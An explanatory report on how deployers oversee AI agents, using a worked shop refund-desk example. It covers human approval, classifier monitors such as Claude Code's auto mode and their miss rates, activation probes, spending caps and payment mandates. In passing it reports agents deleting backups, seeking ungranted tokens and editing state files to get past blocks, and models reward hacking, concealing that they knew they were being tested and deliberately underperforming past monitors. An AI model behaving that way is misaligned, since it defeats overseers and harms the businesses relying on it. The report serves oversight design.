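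The analysts went with the agent's choice 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Asked to justify their decisions, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) points out that the researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started, but that is unlikely to explain such a large effect. Neither option was wrong, so the trial doesn't measure missed errors. It does suggest that a clerk who reads the agent's reasons before looking at the claim will often agree with them.

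Reviewers can also lose the skill they need. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation: the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less able they are to step in when it fails. A clerk who hasn't settled a refund for a year may no longer recognise a reused photo of a broken kettle. Much of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays, so it is unclear how fast agents' reviewers lose their skills. Unfamiliarity with an agent's work can cause trouble much sooner. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that even changing a font size took quite a while in code an agent had written.

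Reviewers often have too much to read. Passi and Singh cite a test in which researchers asked five agents working together which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words that would take about half an hour to read. At $30 an hour, reading such a log would cost the refund desk $15, while having a clerk settle the refund from scratch costs $6.

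The developers coped by taking shortcuts. They treated the plan as a faithful record of what the agent had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was right, skimmed the output, and trusted the agent in areas they didn't know. One shipped a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. Another felt safer when two different agents agreed, although both could make the same mistake. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations. Relying on tests can be better than reading every line if somebody has checked the tests.

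### Designing a review that people can do

A tired reviewer may catch more errors by reviewing fewer cases. Suppose the clerk catches 17% of errors in short sessions and 5% in long ones, the rates from Anthropic's experiment. If she reviews all 1,000 refunds in long sessions, she catches about one of the 20 errors. If she reviews only the 100 doubtful refunds in short sessions, she catches two or three of the 15 errors among them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that, for agents in general, every request uses up some of the reviewer's attention, so sending everything to a person can be less safe than sending only part of it.

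Fewer approval requests don't guarantee better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants were asked about every action. Others first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the share of overreaching actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower among the people who set them. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and then approved much of what came up. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went through, people had approved 133.

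Asking reviewers to make larger decisions may work better than asking them to make fewer small ones. On the refund desk, the manager could approve a rule for hairline cracks instead of 50 separate refunds, and a clerk could approve each day's payments as a batch. The batch total would reveal a loop of duplicate payments that look fine one at a time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists plan review and warnings about irreversible actions among the alternatives to approving every step. The 39% rejection rate for plans is encouraging, but it comes from ordinary use, where nobody knows which plans were bad. A better test would put known errors into plans and count how many of those errors reviewers find.

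#### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

The manager can measure the catch rate by planting errors in the clerk's queue. She prepares refunds she knows are wrong, such as one for a claim the shop has already paid, and makes sure no money moves if the clerk approves one. The planted errors should be about as hard to spot as the agent's real ones, because easier errors would make the measured catch rate too high.

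If the clerk stops 40 of 50 planted errors, the true catch rate is probably between 67% and 89%. At 67%, the $2 check barely pays for itself, so even 50 planted errors leave some doubt about whether the check is worthwhile. Planting all 50 in one week would raise the error rate from 2% to about 7% and might make the clerk unusually alert. Planting five a week for ten weeks would give a fairer result. The manager should also count how many good refunds the clerk stops.

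Anthropic's experiment shows that planted errors can be used to measure a catch rate on a large scale, but not that they keep reviewers alert. Mitchell and colleagues propose giving reviewers a break or retraining when they miss errors, but warn that this is also workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results to judge staff.

#### Rotation, breaks and practice

Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals by one person. Mitchell and colleagues add enforced breaks and regular practice at doing the work without AI. These ideas fit the evidence on fatigue and habituation, but neither paper tests whether a rest or a new reviewer improves the catch rate. The refund desk could test breaks by comparing how many planted errors clerks catch before and after one. Practice is affordable. Having clerks settle 50 refunds a week by hand would cost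 the shop about $230 more than leaving them to the checked agent.

#### Giving the reviewer independent evidence

Giving reviewers better information has more experimental support. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so the request alone doesn't reveal the problem. Hossain and colleagues gave 80 unpaid volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and assigned each person to one of four screens.

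| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence linked to the evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

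Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organising the same facts around the consequence may also have helped. The adjusted difference was 7.9 points, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The design takes its evidence from software that records the agent's actions rather than from the agent's own account.

Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests and refused 14% of the harmless ones. A clerk who checked refunds equally well would stop 15 of the week's 20 errors, but also 139 good refunds. She would probably stop fewer of both, because errors are much rarer among the refunds than unsafe requests were in the experiment.

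The shop can apply this by showing the clerk the order, the courier's record and any earlier refunds directly from its databases, instead of the agent's summary. *Let the Agent Do It?* also proposes that prompts show whether the user could undo the action. For the largest refunds, the clerk could record her own decision before she sees the agent's, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest. This should reduce the deference that the analysts showed, but she has to repeat all of the agent's work, which is too expensive for a refund on an $80 kettle.

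### The objection that review mainly shifts blame

A deployer may want a human reviewer even if that person catches almost nothing. In 2022, the researcher Ben Green argued that people cannot do the oversight that policies on government algorithms expect of them. He also argued that such policies create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. Passi and Singh use the term "moral crumple zone" for people who can take the blame for a failure but are not in a position to prevent it. On the refund desk, that could be a clerk who approved the refund as her 300th of the day.

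The measured catch rates support much of this objection. With a reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors, the refund desk's costs are $1.59 higher per refund than with no check, or about $83,000 a year. A shop that knew this and kept the check would be spending the money mostly to have someone to blame for errors.

Passi and Singh would have developers and deployers share the responsibility. Developers should build agents whose work people can inspect, and deployers should give reviewers the time, training and authority to stop an agent, revoke its access or demand that it redo the work. Mitchell and colleagues add that reviewers should not benefit from approving the agent's output, and that employers should drop targets that reward volume. They also point out that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes a series of actions that the person has to follow and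 authorise. This is their reply to people who expect reviewers to adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines.

These changes would make it fairer to hold a reviewer responsible, but she might still miss too many errors. Green proposed that agencies be required to show evidence that people can oversee an algorithm before adopting it. A refund desk can apply the same standard by planting errors for its clerk to find. If she catches only 14% of them even with enough time and good information, the manager should stop counting her approval as a safeguard.

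## Checking by software: what automated reviewers add

Software can check every refund without getting tired, usually for much less than a clerk costs, but the problems it catches depend on what it examines.

The simplest check is a fixed rule. Before a refund goes out, a few lines of ordinary code can compare the amount with the order total and look for an earlier refund on the same order. A rule like this costs almost nothing, gives the same answer every time and would have stopped both the $160 double payment and the weekend loop. Tests can check finished work in a similar way, as when programmers run new code on examples with known results. But rules and tests catch only the errors somebody has thought of, and no simple rule can be used to tell whether a blurred photo shows a crack.

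A second AI model can attempt that judgement. It receives the proposed action and some of what led up to it, then approves or blocks the action. It can handle cases that nobody wrote a rule for, but it makes mistakes of its own.

Monitors examine the agent as well as its actions. Some read the reasoning that the agent writes while it works, and others measure activity inside the model. These monitors may reveal that an agent cheated even when its finished work looks fine.

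### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode combines fixed rules with a second model. Since version 2.1.283 it has been the default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). As Anthropic described the design in March, it sorts the agent's actions into three tiers:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead at once. So do actions that the user has specifically allowed. Auto mode ignores very broad permissions, such as one to run any Python program, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the check.
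2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can review them later.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags an action, it reviews the same material again and reasons before deciding. On 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the quick stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But the second stage also clears some dangerous actions that the first had rightly flagged. In a separate set of real cases where the agent had overstepped, adding the second stage raised the share of misses from 6.6% to 17%.

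The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue the classifier into approving something. It also removes the results of tool calls, which may contain instructions planted by an attacker. But the classifier then can't check where the agent got a detail. On the refund desk, it would receive a request to refund order 4417 but not the database result showing who placed that order.

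The classifier has more than twenty default rules for what to block, such as destroying data, sending it outside the company, weakening security or skipping a review on shared systems. One covers agents that look for access tokens nobody gave them, much as the agent at PocketOS did. The classifier also checks whether the user authorised the action. It is instructed to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised, so a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't permit deleting a whole batch of them.

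When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand. If no user is present, the program stops. The classifier should never approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address. Users who want to go ahead with these must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

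Some companies that use auto mode add their own limits. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, reports that engineers at the self-driving company Nuro forbid the most dangerous deletions. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. At the software company Gusto, auto mode blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions, and one engineer checks each call himself when he works on live infrastructure.

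### Anthropic's own measurements

The 17% miss rate comes from 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged later, so it leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic has since changed the classifier, and its miss rate on attacks constructed by the evaluator Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%.

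The production figures in the previous section (serious unintended harm in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions) come from May and June 2026. Anthropic used only accounts that allow this use of their data, and had a model rate how severe the harm was in each flagged session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. "Serious" meant at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. The gap also appeared at the other severity levels Anthropic tested.

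This comparison doesn't prove that auto mode prevented the harm. Users chose their own mode, and many may, like the Gusto engineer, prefer manual mode for work on live systems, where serious harm is easiest to cause. The gap could then appear even if the classifier never blocked anything.

The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose the safety systems flag one in 1,000 manual sessions but three in 1,000 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then occur in 6.3 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, which reverses the result. Because a model did the grading, it may also have missed the same kinds of harm as the classifier, making auto mode look safer than it was. Assigning users to a mode at random would keep their choice of mode from skewing the comparison, and grading a random sample of all sessions would remove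 the reliance on flagged ones.

Anthropic also commissioned a test of prompt injection, in which instructions in text the agent reads, such as a webpage, try to hijack it. None of the 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode succeeded. But the classifier accounts for little of this result, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, wants more independent confirmation before believing that the problem is solved.

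### When the permission is unclear

Auto mode has performed worst in tests where the user's aim was clear but the limits on the agent's actions were not. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 such maintenance tasks, and auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went too far. More than a third of all the actions that changed something never reached the classifier, because the agent carried them out by editing files inside the project. For example, when the usual command was unavailable, agents edited the file that recorded the system's state.

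Even among the actions it judged, the classifier missed 70.3% of those that went too far and blocked 31.9% of those that were fine. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to their deliberately ambiguous tasks and don't regard the two results as contradictory.

In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same tasks on newer versions of three products (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). Claude Code's checker approved 54% of the forbidden actions and blocked 37% of the permitted ones. The figures were 93% and 10% for OpenAI's Codex, and 80% and 31% for Alibaba's Qwen Code. None of the three blocked forbidden actions significantly more often than permitted ones, so on these tasks a block was very weak evidence that an action was forbidden.

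The main reason was missing information. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had looked up. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the user hadn't specified this. A careful person with the same information would also have had to guess.

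Yang and colleagues then added a statement to each request saying whose objects the agent could change and where. When the checkers judged the same actions again, both kinds of error became rarer:

| Checker | Forbidden actions approved: before, after | Permitted actions blocked: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67%, 8% | 42%, 2% |
| Codex | 92%, 20–26% | 10%, 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80%, 20% | 29%, 2% |

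(The "before" figures differ from the earlier ones because the checkers don't always give the same answer twice.)

Spelling out the limits helped the agents even more than it helped the checkers. In 384 new runs with explicit limits, no agent proposed a forbidden action. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. For Qwen Code, which often left tasks unfinished for other reasons, it rose from 21% to 49%.

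Using a stronger model as the checker didn't help in the same way. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 out of 35. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused to answer at the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

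Letting the checker read the results of earlier tool calls helped only when the limits were stated. Across ten model settings, it cut misses from 9% to 2% when there was a stated limit, but misses stayed at around 60% when there wasn't. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, so a checker that can't read the earlier lookup can't determine who owns the job. The same problem arises with order 4417, and auto mode's defence against planted instructions makes it harder to solve.

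An automated checker may not enforce limits even when it has been told what they are. In one run with the rules stated, Codex's checker rated 30 forbidden actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them. Most of its written reasons mentioned that the damage would be small or reversible.

Stating limits probably helped more in this study than it would at work. The researchers took their statements from the answer key, so each one was complete, whereas a manager's policy will have gaps, such as the missing rule on hairline cracks.

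#### What these rates would cost the refund desk

Suppose a software check costs 5 cents per refund and each false block costs $10, as before. The rates that different researchers measured for Claude Code's checker would then lead to opposite decisions, leaving out the rare $100,000 loss:

| Rates taken from | Errors missed | Good refunds blocked | Cost per refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 100% | 0% | $3.30 |
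| Anthropic's own cases | 17% | 0.4% | $0.90 |
| Ji and colleagues, ambiguous requests | 70.3% | 31.9% | $5.59 |
| Yang and colleagues, before stating limits | 67% | 42% | $6.48 |
| Yang and colleagues, after stating limits | 8% | 2% | $0.79 |

False blocks account for more than half the cost in both expensive cases. They would cost less if the agent could find another way on its own, as it often can in coding, but a customer whose refund is blocked has to wait for a clerk.

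A permission checker also covers only part of what the shop needs checked. If the agent mistakes a shadow for a crack, it still has permission to make the payment, so a checker like auto mode's would let it through. To catch that error, the shop needs a second model that looks at the photo and judges the claim against the returns policy. None of these studies measured how well a model does that.

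### Reading the agent's reasoning and internal activity

A monitor that reads the agent's written reasoning may catch an action that looks harmless but has harmful reasoning behind it. Auto mode ignores that reasoning, so it can still block a harmful action that the agent has justified convincingly. Anthropic therefore regards the two methods as complementary.

Written reasoning may be becoming less useful for this purpose. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text.

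A probe is a small calculation that measures how strongly a particular pattern is present in a model's activations. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, or getting a good score without doing the task as intended, for example by copying a remembered solution. The researchers first found an internal signal of such cheating by comparing activations on simple made-up examples. In tests of three open-weight models, they counted cheating in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. Their probes caught some cases that a monitor that read the models' written reasoning had missed.

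Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, argues that having a second model read everything is too slow and expensive. That may be true for a developer with hundreds of millions of transcripts. Auto mode avoids much of the expense because routine actions skip the classifier and most others get a one-word verdict.

A probe tests for something its designers chose in advance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a more open-ended method that translates activations into text. One model writes a description of the activations, and another tries to reconstruct them from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activations. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which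 the model had registered that it was being tested but hadn't said so, which matters to a deployer who relies on a trial.

But the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so a plausible description can be wrong. Lindsey says Anthropic now runs monitors in production based on tools of this kind, but the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a main defence. Most deployers can't run such monitors themselves. A business that rents a closed model can't access its activations, so it depends on the developer to monitor them.

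### How much a second check adds

A second check helps only if it catches what the first missed. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, the classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and people refused only six of those. Together, the classifier and the people caught 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

The testers refused about 14% of all the commands but only 5% of those the classifier missed. If their misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, and the combined catch rate would have been 90.5%. Chance alone would rarely produce a shortfall that large. People and software probably miss some of the same kinds of dangerous commands, perhaps because those commands resemble routine ones. Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used, so a few of them may account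 for most of the shared misses.

For two checks with catch rates d₁ and d₂ and independent misses, the combined rate is:

1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)

Two checks that each catch 80% of errors would together catch 96% if their misses were independent. If the second catches only 30% of the errors the first misses, together they catch 86%. The manager therefore needs to measure the second check on the errors the first one missed, because its overall catch rate may greatly overstate how much it adds.

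Suppose the 5-cent software check on the refund desk catches 80% of errors. Ordinary errors then cause an expected loss of 60 cents per refund, so a clerk's $2 review would cost more than it saved even if she caught all of them. If the software also stops 80% of the rare $100,000 losses, the expected loss from both kinds of error is $2.60 per refund. A clerk who independently catches 80% of the remaining errors saves $2.08, barely more than her review costs. If she tends to miss the same errors as the software, to the same degree as the testers did, she catches about 30% and saves 79 cents.

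A human reviewer is more useful where the software lacks the information to decide, for example if she phones a customer about a doubtful photo. False blocks also add up. If two checks each independently stop 5% of good refunds, together they will delay nearly 10%.

An agent may share more errors with an automated checker than with a human one, especially if the agent and checker are the same model, because a model often repeats its own mistakes. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3.7 Max was both the agent and the checker in Qwen Code. Using a different developer's model as the checker seems a sensible precaution, but none of these experiments tested whether it helps.

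### The worry about false confidence

Critics of using AI to check AI say it creates false confidence, because the deployer sees a safeguard, stops looking, and learns too late about errors the agent and its checker share. There is evidence for this. A buyer who has read that the classifier catches 89% of dangerous commands won't expect it to miss 70% of the actions that exceed an ambiguous request. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed GPT-6 Astra's deliberate underperformance. People also leave a checked agent alone for longer. According to Vorwerck, Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default.

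The classifier would nevertheless keep its advantage on obvious dangers even if agents were used much more. In the tester experiment, people let through almost eight times as many dangerous commands as the classifier did. If such commands stayed equally common, a company could give its agents almost eight times as much work before the classifier let through as many as people had under manual approval. Whether the classifier is too unreliable to use therefore depends on what would replace it.

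That argument doesn't apply to unclear permissions, where nobody has compared the classifier with people on the same actions. It also doesn't help a shop whose main problem is misjudged photos.

The manager can test how far to trust a software checker by planting errors, as she did for the clerk. This is much easier with software because it doesn't get suspicious or tired. She can run 1,000 wrong refunds through it in an afternoon, and if it catches 80% of them, she knows its catch rate to within about 2.5 percentage points. She should include claims on which the policy is vague, and keep the results separate for each kind of error. If the checker catches 95% of duplicate payments but only 30% of misjudged cracks, she can have the clerk stop checking for duplicates and look at photos instead.

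## Limiting what an agent may do, and widening the limits

When the clerk and the software checker both miss a wrong refund, the shop pays it. A limit, such as the $200 cap in the payment system, restricts what the agent can do whether or not anybody notices a mistake.

The most official advice on such limits is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate published in May 2026 with the American agencies CISA and NSA and their counterparts in Britain, Canada and New Zealand. It calls governance, monitoring and human oversight "essential prerequisites" and puts reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency. It gives no figures for what any safeguard costs or saves.

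They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Whether paying refunds counts as low-risk depends largely on the agent's limits. An agent that can pay at most $200, and only to the card used for the purchase, poses much less risk than one with access to the shop's whole bank account.

### Permissions, credentials and backups

The basic principle is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. The refund agent needs to read orders and tracking pages, send emails and pay refunds, but not to change a customer's address or add a new bank account.

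The agencies describe what can happen when a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only once, at the start. An attacker who takes over a minor tool that the agent uses can change contracts and approve payments through the agent. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

Security engineers call it a confused deputy problem when someone who lacks a permission gets a trusted party that has it to act for them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, explains that language models are especially prone to this because they tend to treat whatever they receive as a legitimate instruction. The framework recommends passing on less authority each time one agent hands work to another, and checking authority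 again before every sensitive action.

A manager may not know which permissions an agent needs. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests which ones a coding agent needs by removing them one at a time. Coding agents read instruction files that come with a project, and an attacker can hide requests in them, such as one to upload an archive to an outside server before renaming a function. The paper's tool runs the task with every permission requested in the file, then again with one removed. If the finished code passes the same tests both times, the task didn't need that permission. The tool flagged all 314 malicious files and three of 85 harmless ones, at an average cost of 22 cents per file.

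The refund manager can do the same with her trial cases. But a permission needed for only one refund in 1,000 will look unnecessary in a small trial, so the agent should pass a case to a clerk when it lacks the access to handle it.

Each agent also needs its own credentials. If the agent shares a login with the clerks, the shop can't tell who made a payment, and can't lock out the agent without locking out the clerks too. The agencies recommend credentials that expire when the job is done, and separate credentials for high-impact actions, issued only at the moment of use.

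Records and backups should be kept where the agent can't change them. In another of the agencies' examples, an employee asks a software-update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. At PocketOS, an agent deleted the backups along with the live data. Backups should be in a separate account that none of the agent's credentials can open, and somebody should occasionally try restoring from them.

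These limits take work to maintain. Anthropic describes Claude Code's sandbox, a closed-off environment in which the agent can do little damage, as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Limits also make agents less useful. Reid and colleagues consulted Australian firms and found that those with customer-facing agents mostly kept them to narrow, high-volume jobs, which gave the firms more control but meant the agents could solve fewer problems.

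### What a spending cap is worth

The rare loss on the refund desk was $100,000 because nothing stopped the loop before Monday. Suppose the manager gives the agent a $5,000 float, like petty cash. Once the agent has paid that out, the payment system blocks further refunds until a clerk reviews the payments and tops up the float. Refunds total $80,000 a week, so the clerk tops it up 16 times a week. This adds about 3 cents per refund if each top-up costs as much as an ordinary check.

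The expected cost of the rare loss then falls from $10 to 50 cents per refund. Leaving out the 3 cents, the options compare as follows:

| Who settles the refund | Rare loss of $100,000 | Rare loss capped at $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk | $7.50 | $7.50 |
| Agent, unchecked | $13.30 | $3.80 |
| Agent, check catches 80% | $4.90 | $3.00 |
| Agent, check catches 13.6% | $13.53 | $5.32 |

The cap reduces what the good check saves from $8.40 to 80 cents per refund. The cap costs almost nothing, yet it replaces most of the value of the clerk's review and lets the shop use the agent profitably even without review.

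The cap also reduces how much the manager has to know about how often the loop happens. Nobody has measured that rate, and 1 in 10,000 was a guess. Without the cap, the unchecked agent beats the clerk only if the loop is rarer than about 1 in 23,800 refunds, which by the rule of three takes about 71,000 cases without a loop to show. The cap raises that threshold to about 1 in 1,190, which takes about 3,600 cases, or less than four weeks of the shop's inbox.

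A cap on an agent's spending has to cover the total, because a limit of $200 per customer still lets the agent pay out $100,000 across 500 customers. The payments company Dakota notes in its documentation that if each payee has a separate budget, adding a payee also raises the amount the agent can spend. Dakota therefore requires an overall ceiling before anyone can add a payee.

A tight cap also blocks legitimate refunds. If requests arrive evenly through the week, a $5,000 float runs out in about ten hours, and most weekend customers have to wait until Monday. The manager could allow $25,000 for the weekend instead. If every rare loss were that large, the unchecked agent would cost $5.80 per refund, still less than a clerk.

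#### Delays

The shop could also hold each payment in a queue where staff can cancel it. The hold has to last longer than the shop is left unattended. In the 50-hour weekend loop, a 24-hour hold would still release the payments from the first 26 hours, which total $52,000. A 72-hour hold would release none of them before Monday, but every honest customer would wait three days for a refund.

#### Stopping everything the agent has started

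Some agents can start others, for example to work through a Christmas backlog. If the manager stops only the main agent, its sub-agents may carry on with nobody in charge. Reid and colleagues recommend that stopping an agent should also stop everything it has started. In case the stop signal fails, each sub-agent should have a time limit, and the platform should cap how many can run at once and the resources they can use.

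The sub-agents also have to share the float. Twenty of them with $5,000 each could lose the original $100,000.

### Where limits can't replace checking

The cap does nothing about the 20 ordinary errors a week, which still cost the shop $3 per refund. It also doesn't help customers whom the agent wrongly refuses, because a refusal costs the shop no money and so can't trigger the cap.

Limits work best when the harm grows with something countable, such as dollars, deleted records or emails sent, and each unit does little damage. They work badly when a single permitted action does all the harm. For example, an agent could stay within any reasonable limit on emails and still send one customer's medical details to another, and nobody could take that email back.

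Restricting what the agent sees helps when each case concerns one person, since an agent can't reveal a record it never received. It helps less when the work mixes confidential information from several people. Reid and colleagues cite tests in which models summarised meetings between several parties and leaked private information in roughly 40% of cases, despite explicit privacy instructions.

Limiting an agent's actions doesn't prevent bad advice. A law firm can stop an agent from filing a brief, but the danger is in the brief's content, so a lawyer still has to read it. Some jobs also require dangerous permissions. An agent that repairs a live database has to be able to change it, and a limit tight enough to prevent damage would also prevent the repair. For such work, the deployer needs good backups and a check before the change takes effect.

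### How a seller knows whom an agent acts for

The refund agent pays through its employer's systems, which already record what it may do. Buying from strangers is harder. Suppose a customer's shopping agent tries to buy a kettle from the shop. In an ordinary card payment, the shop and the bank assume that the cardholder pressed "pay" herself. If an agent pressed it, they can't tell whether she wanted a kettle or how much she was willing to spend.

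Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure sign-in, says settling a payment dispute requires establishing what the user authorised, what the agent was allowed to do, and whether the purchase stayed within those limits.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, tries to make those questions answerable with mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what an agent may buy and how it may pay. Suppose the customer tells her agent to buy a kettle for at most $80 from any of three shops, without asking her again. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase would go like this:

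1. The agent drafts two open mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the limits that a payment mandate can contain, including a range of amounts, a list of sellers, a list of cards and, for repeated purchases, a total budget.
2. The customer reads and approves both on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software with no language model involved. The mandates include the agent's cryptographic key, so no other agent can use them, and they should expire as soon as the task allows.
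3. The agent finds a kettle for $72. The shop sends it a signed checkout with the item and the price.
4. The agent signs two closed mandates for this one purchase. Each contains a hash of the checkout, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the item or the price.
5. The credential provider, which holds the customer's card details, compares the payment mandate with her limits. If everything matches, it gives the agent a payment credential for this purchase.
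6. The agent passes the credential and the purchase mandate to the shop, which makes its own comparison. The shop's payment processor confirms that the credential belongs to this checkout. Both then send signed receipts.
7. If the customer disputes the charge, an investigator recomputes the hash and verifies that the mandates, receipts and limits fit together.

Ordinary software must make all of these comparisons, even at a company that uses an AI agent for sales, so that a persuasive shopping agent can't talk the shop into accepting $95.

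One rule depends more on the agent, which must not use its open mandates for a second purchase unless the first attempt has been rejected. Otherwise it could buy three kettles from three shops. Each shop sees only its own sale, so the credential provider is probably best placed to notice a breach.

Mandates show whether the agent stayed within its limits, but not whether those limits expressed what the customer wanted. If she wanted an electric kettle but signed a mandate that said only "kettle", the agent may buy a stovetop one, and the evidence will favour the seller. Her protection therefore depends heavily on how carefully she reads the mandate before signing it, and approval fatigue could return at that step. AP2 also does not specify how the parties resolve a dispute once they have the evidence, or how one shopping agent could pass a mandate to another.

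#### Status in late 2026

Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance in April 2026. According to The Paypers' *Google donates Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*, version 0.2 came out at the same time and added support for purchases made without the customer present. The FIDO Alliance (2026) is using AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent as starting points for a common standard. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the working group. Kaushik describes the two as complementary, with AP2 covering how people give consent and delegate, and Verifiable Intent turning that consent into evidence others can verify.

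Few people seem to be paying this way yet. In late July, *AP2*, a guide by the software vendor Lumar, put adoption at "early pilots". PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that in October EMVCo, the card industry's technical standards body, was still developing its own way for banks and sellers to look up what a customer had authorised. It also reports a survey in which 56% of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise a payment.

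A seller may have to support several schemes. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single scheme will win. However, PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reports that by late November rival AI companies were working on common protocols for agents.

### A ladder of authority

Limits don't have to stay where they started. The agencies recommend giving an agent more access and independence in phases, and taking them back after failures. On the refund desk, the phases might look like this, with thresholds that another shop would set differently:

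| The agent may | Evidence needed first | What moves it back down |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest a decision, which a clerk makes and carries out | A test on old cases | Suggestions that cost the clerk more time than they save |
| Prepare payments, which a clerk approves | 300 graded cases with at most six errors | A clear rise in the errors that clerks or audits find |
| Pay simple refunds alone, from a $5,000 float | 3,000 simple cases without an error | Three errors in 500 audited cases |
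| Pay most refunds up to $200 alone, including damage claims | A separate trial on damage claims, and a checker that catches planted errors | The same kind of audit for each type of claim |

With six errors in 300 cases, the true error rate is probably below 4%. At 4%, the unchecked agent with its float would cost $6.80 per refund, still less than a clerk. For simple refunds, such as unopened returns that the courier has confirmed, the manager asks for 3,000 cases without an error, which would mean the error rate is probably below 0.1%.

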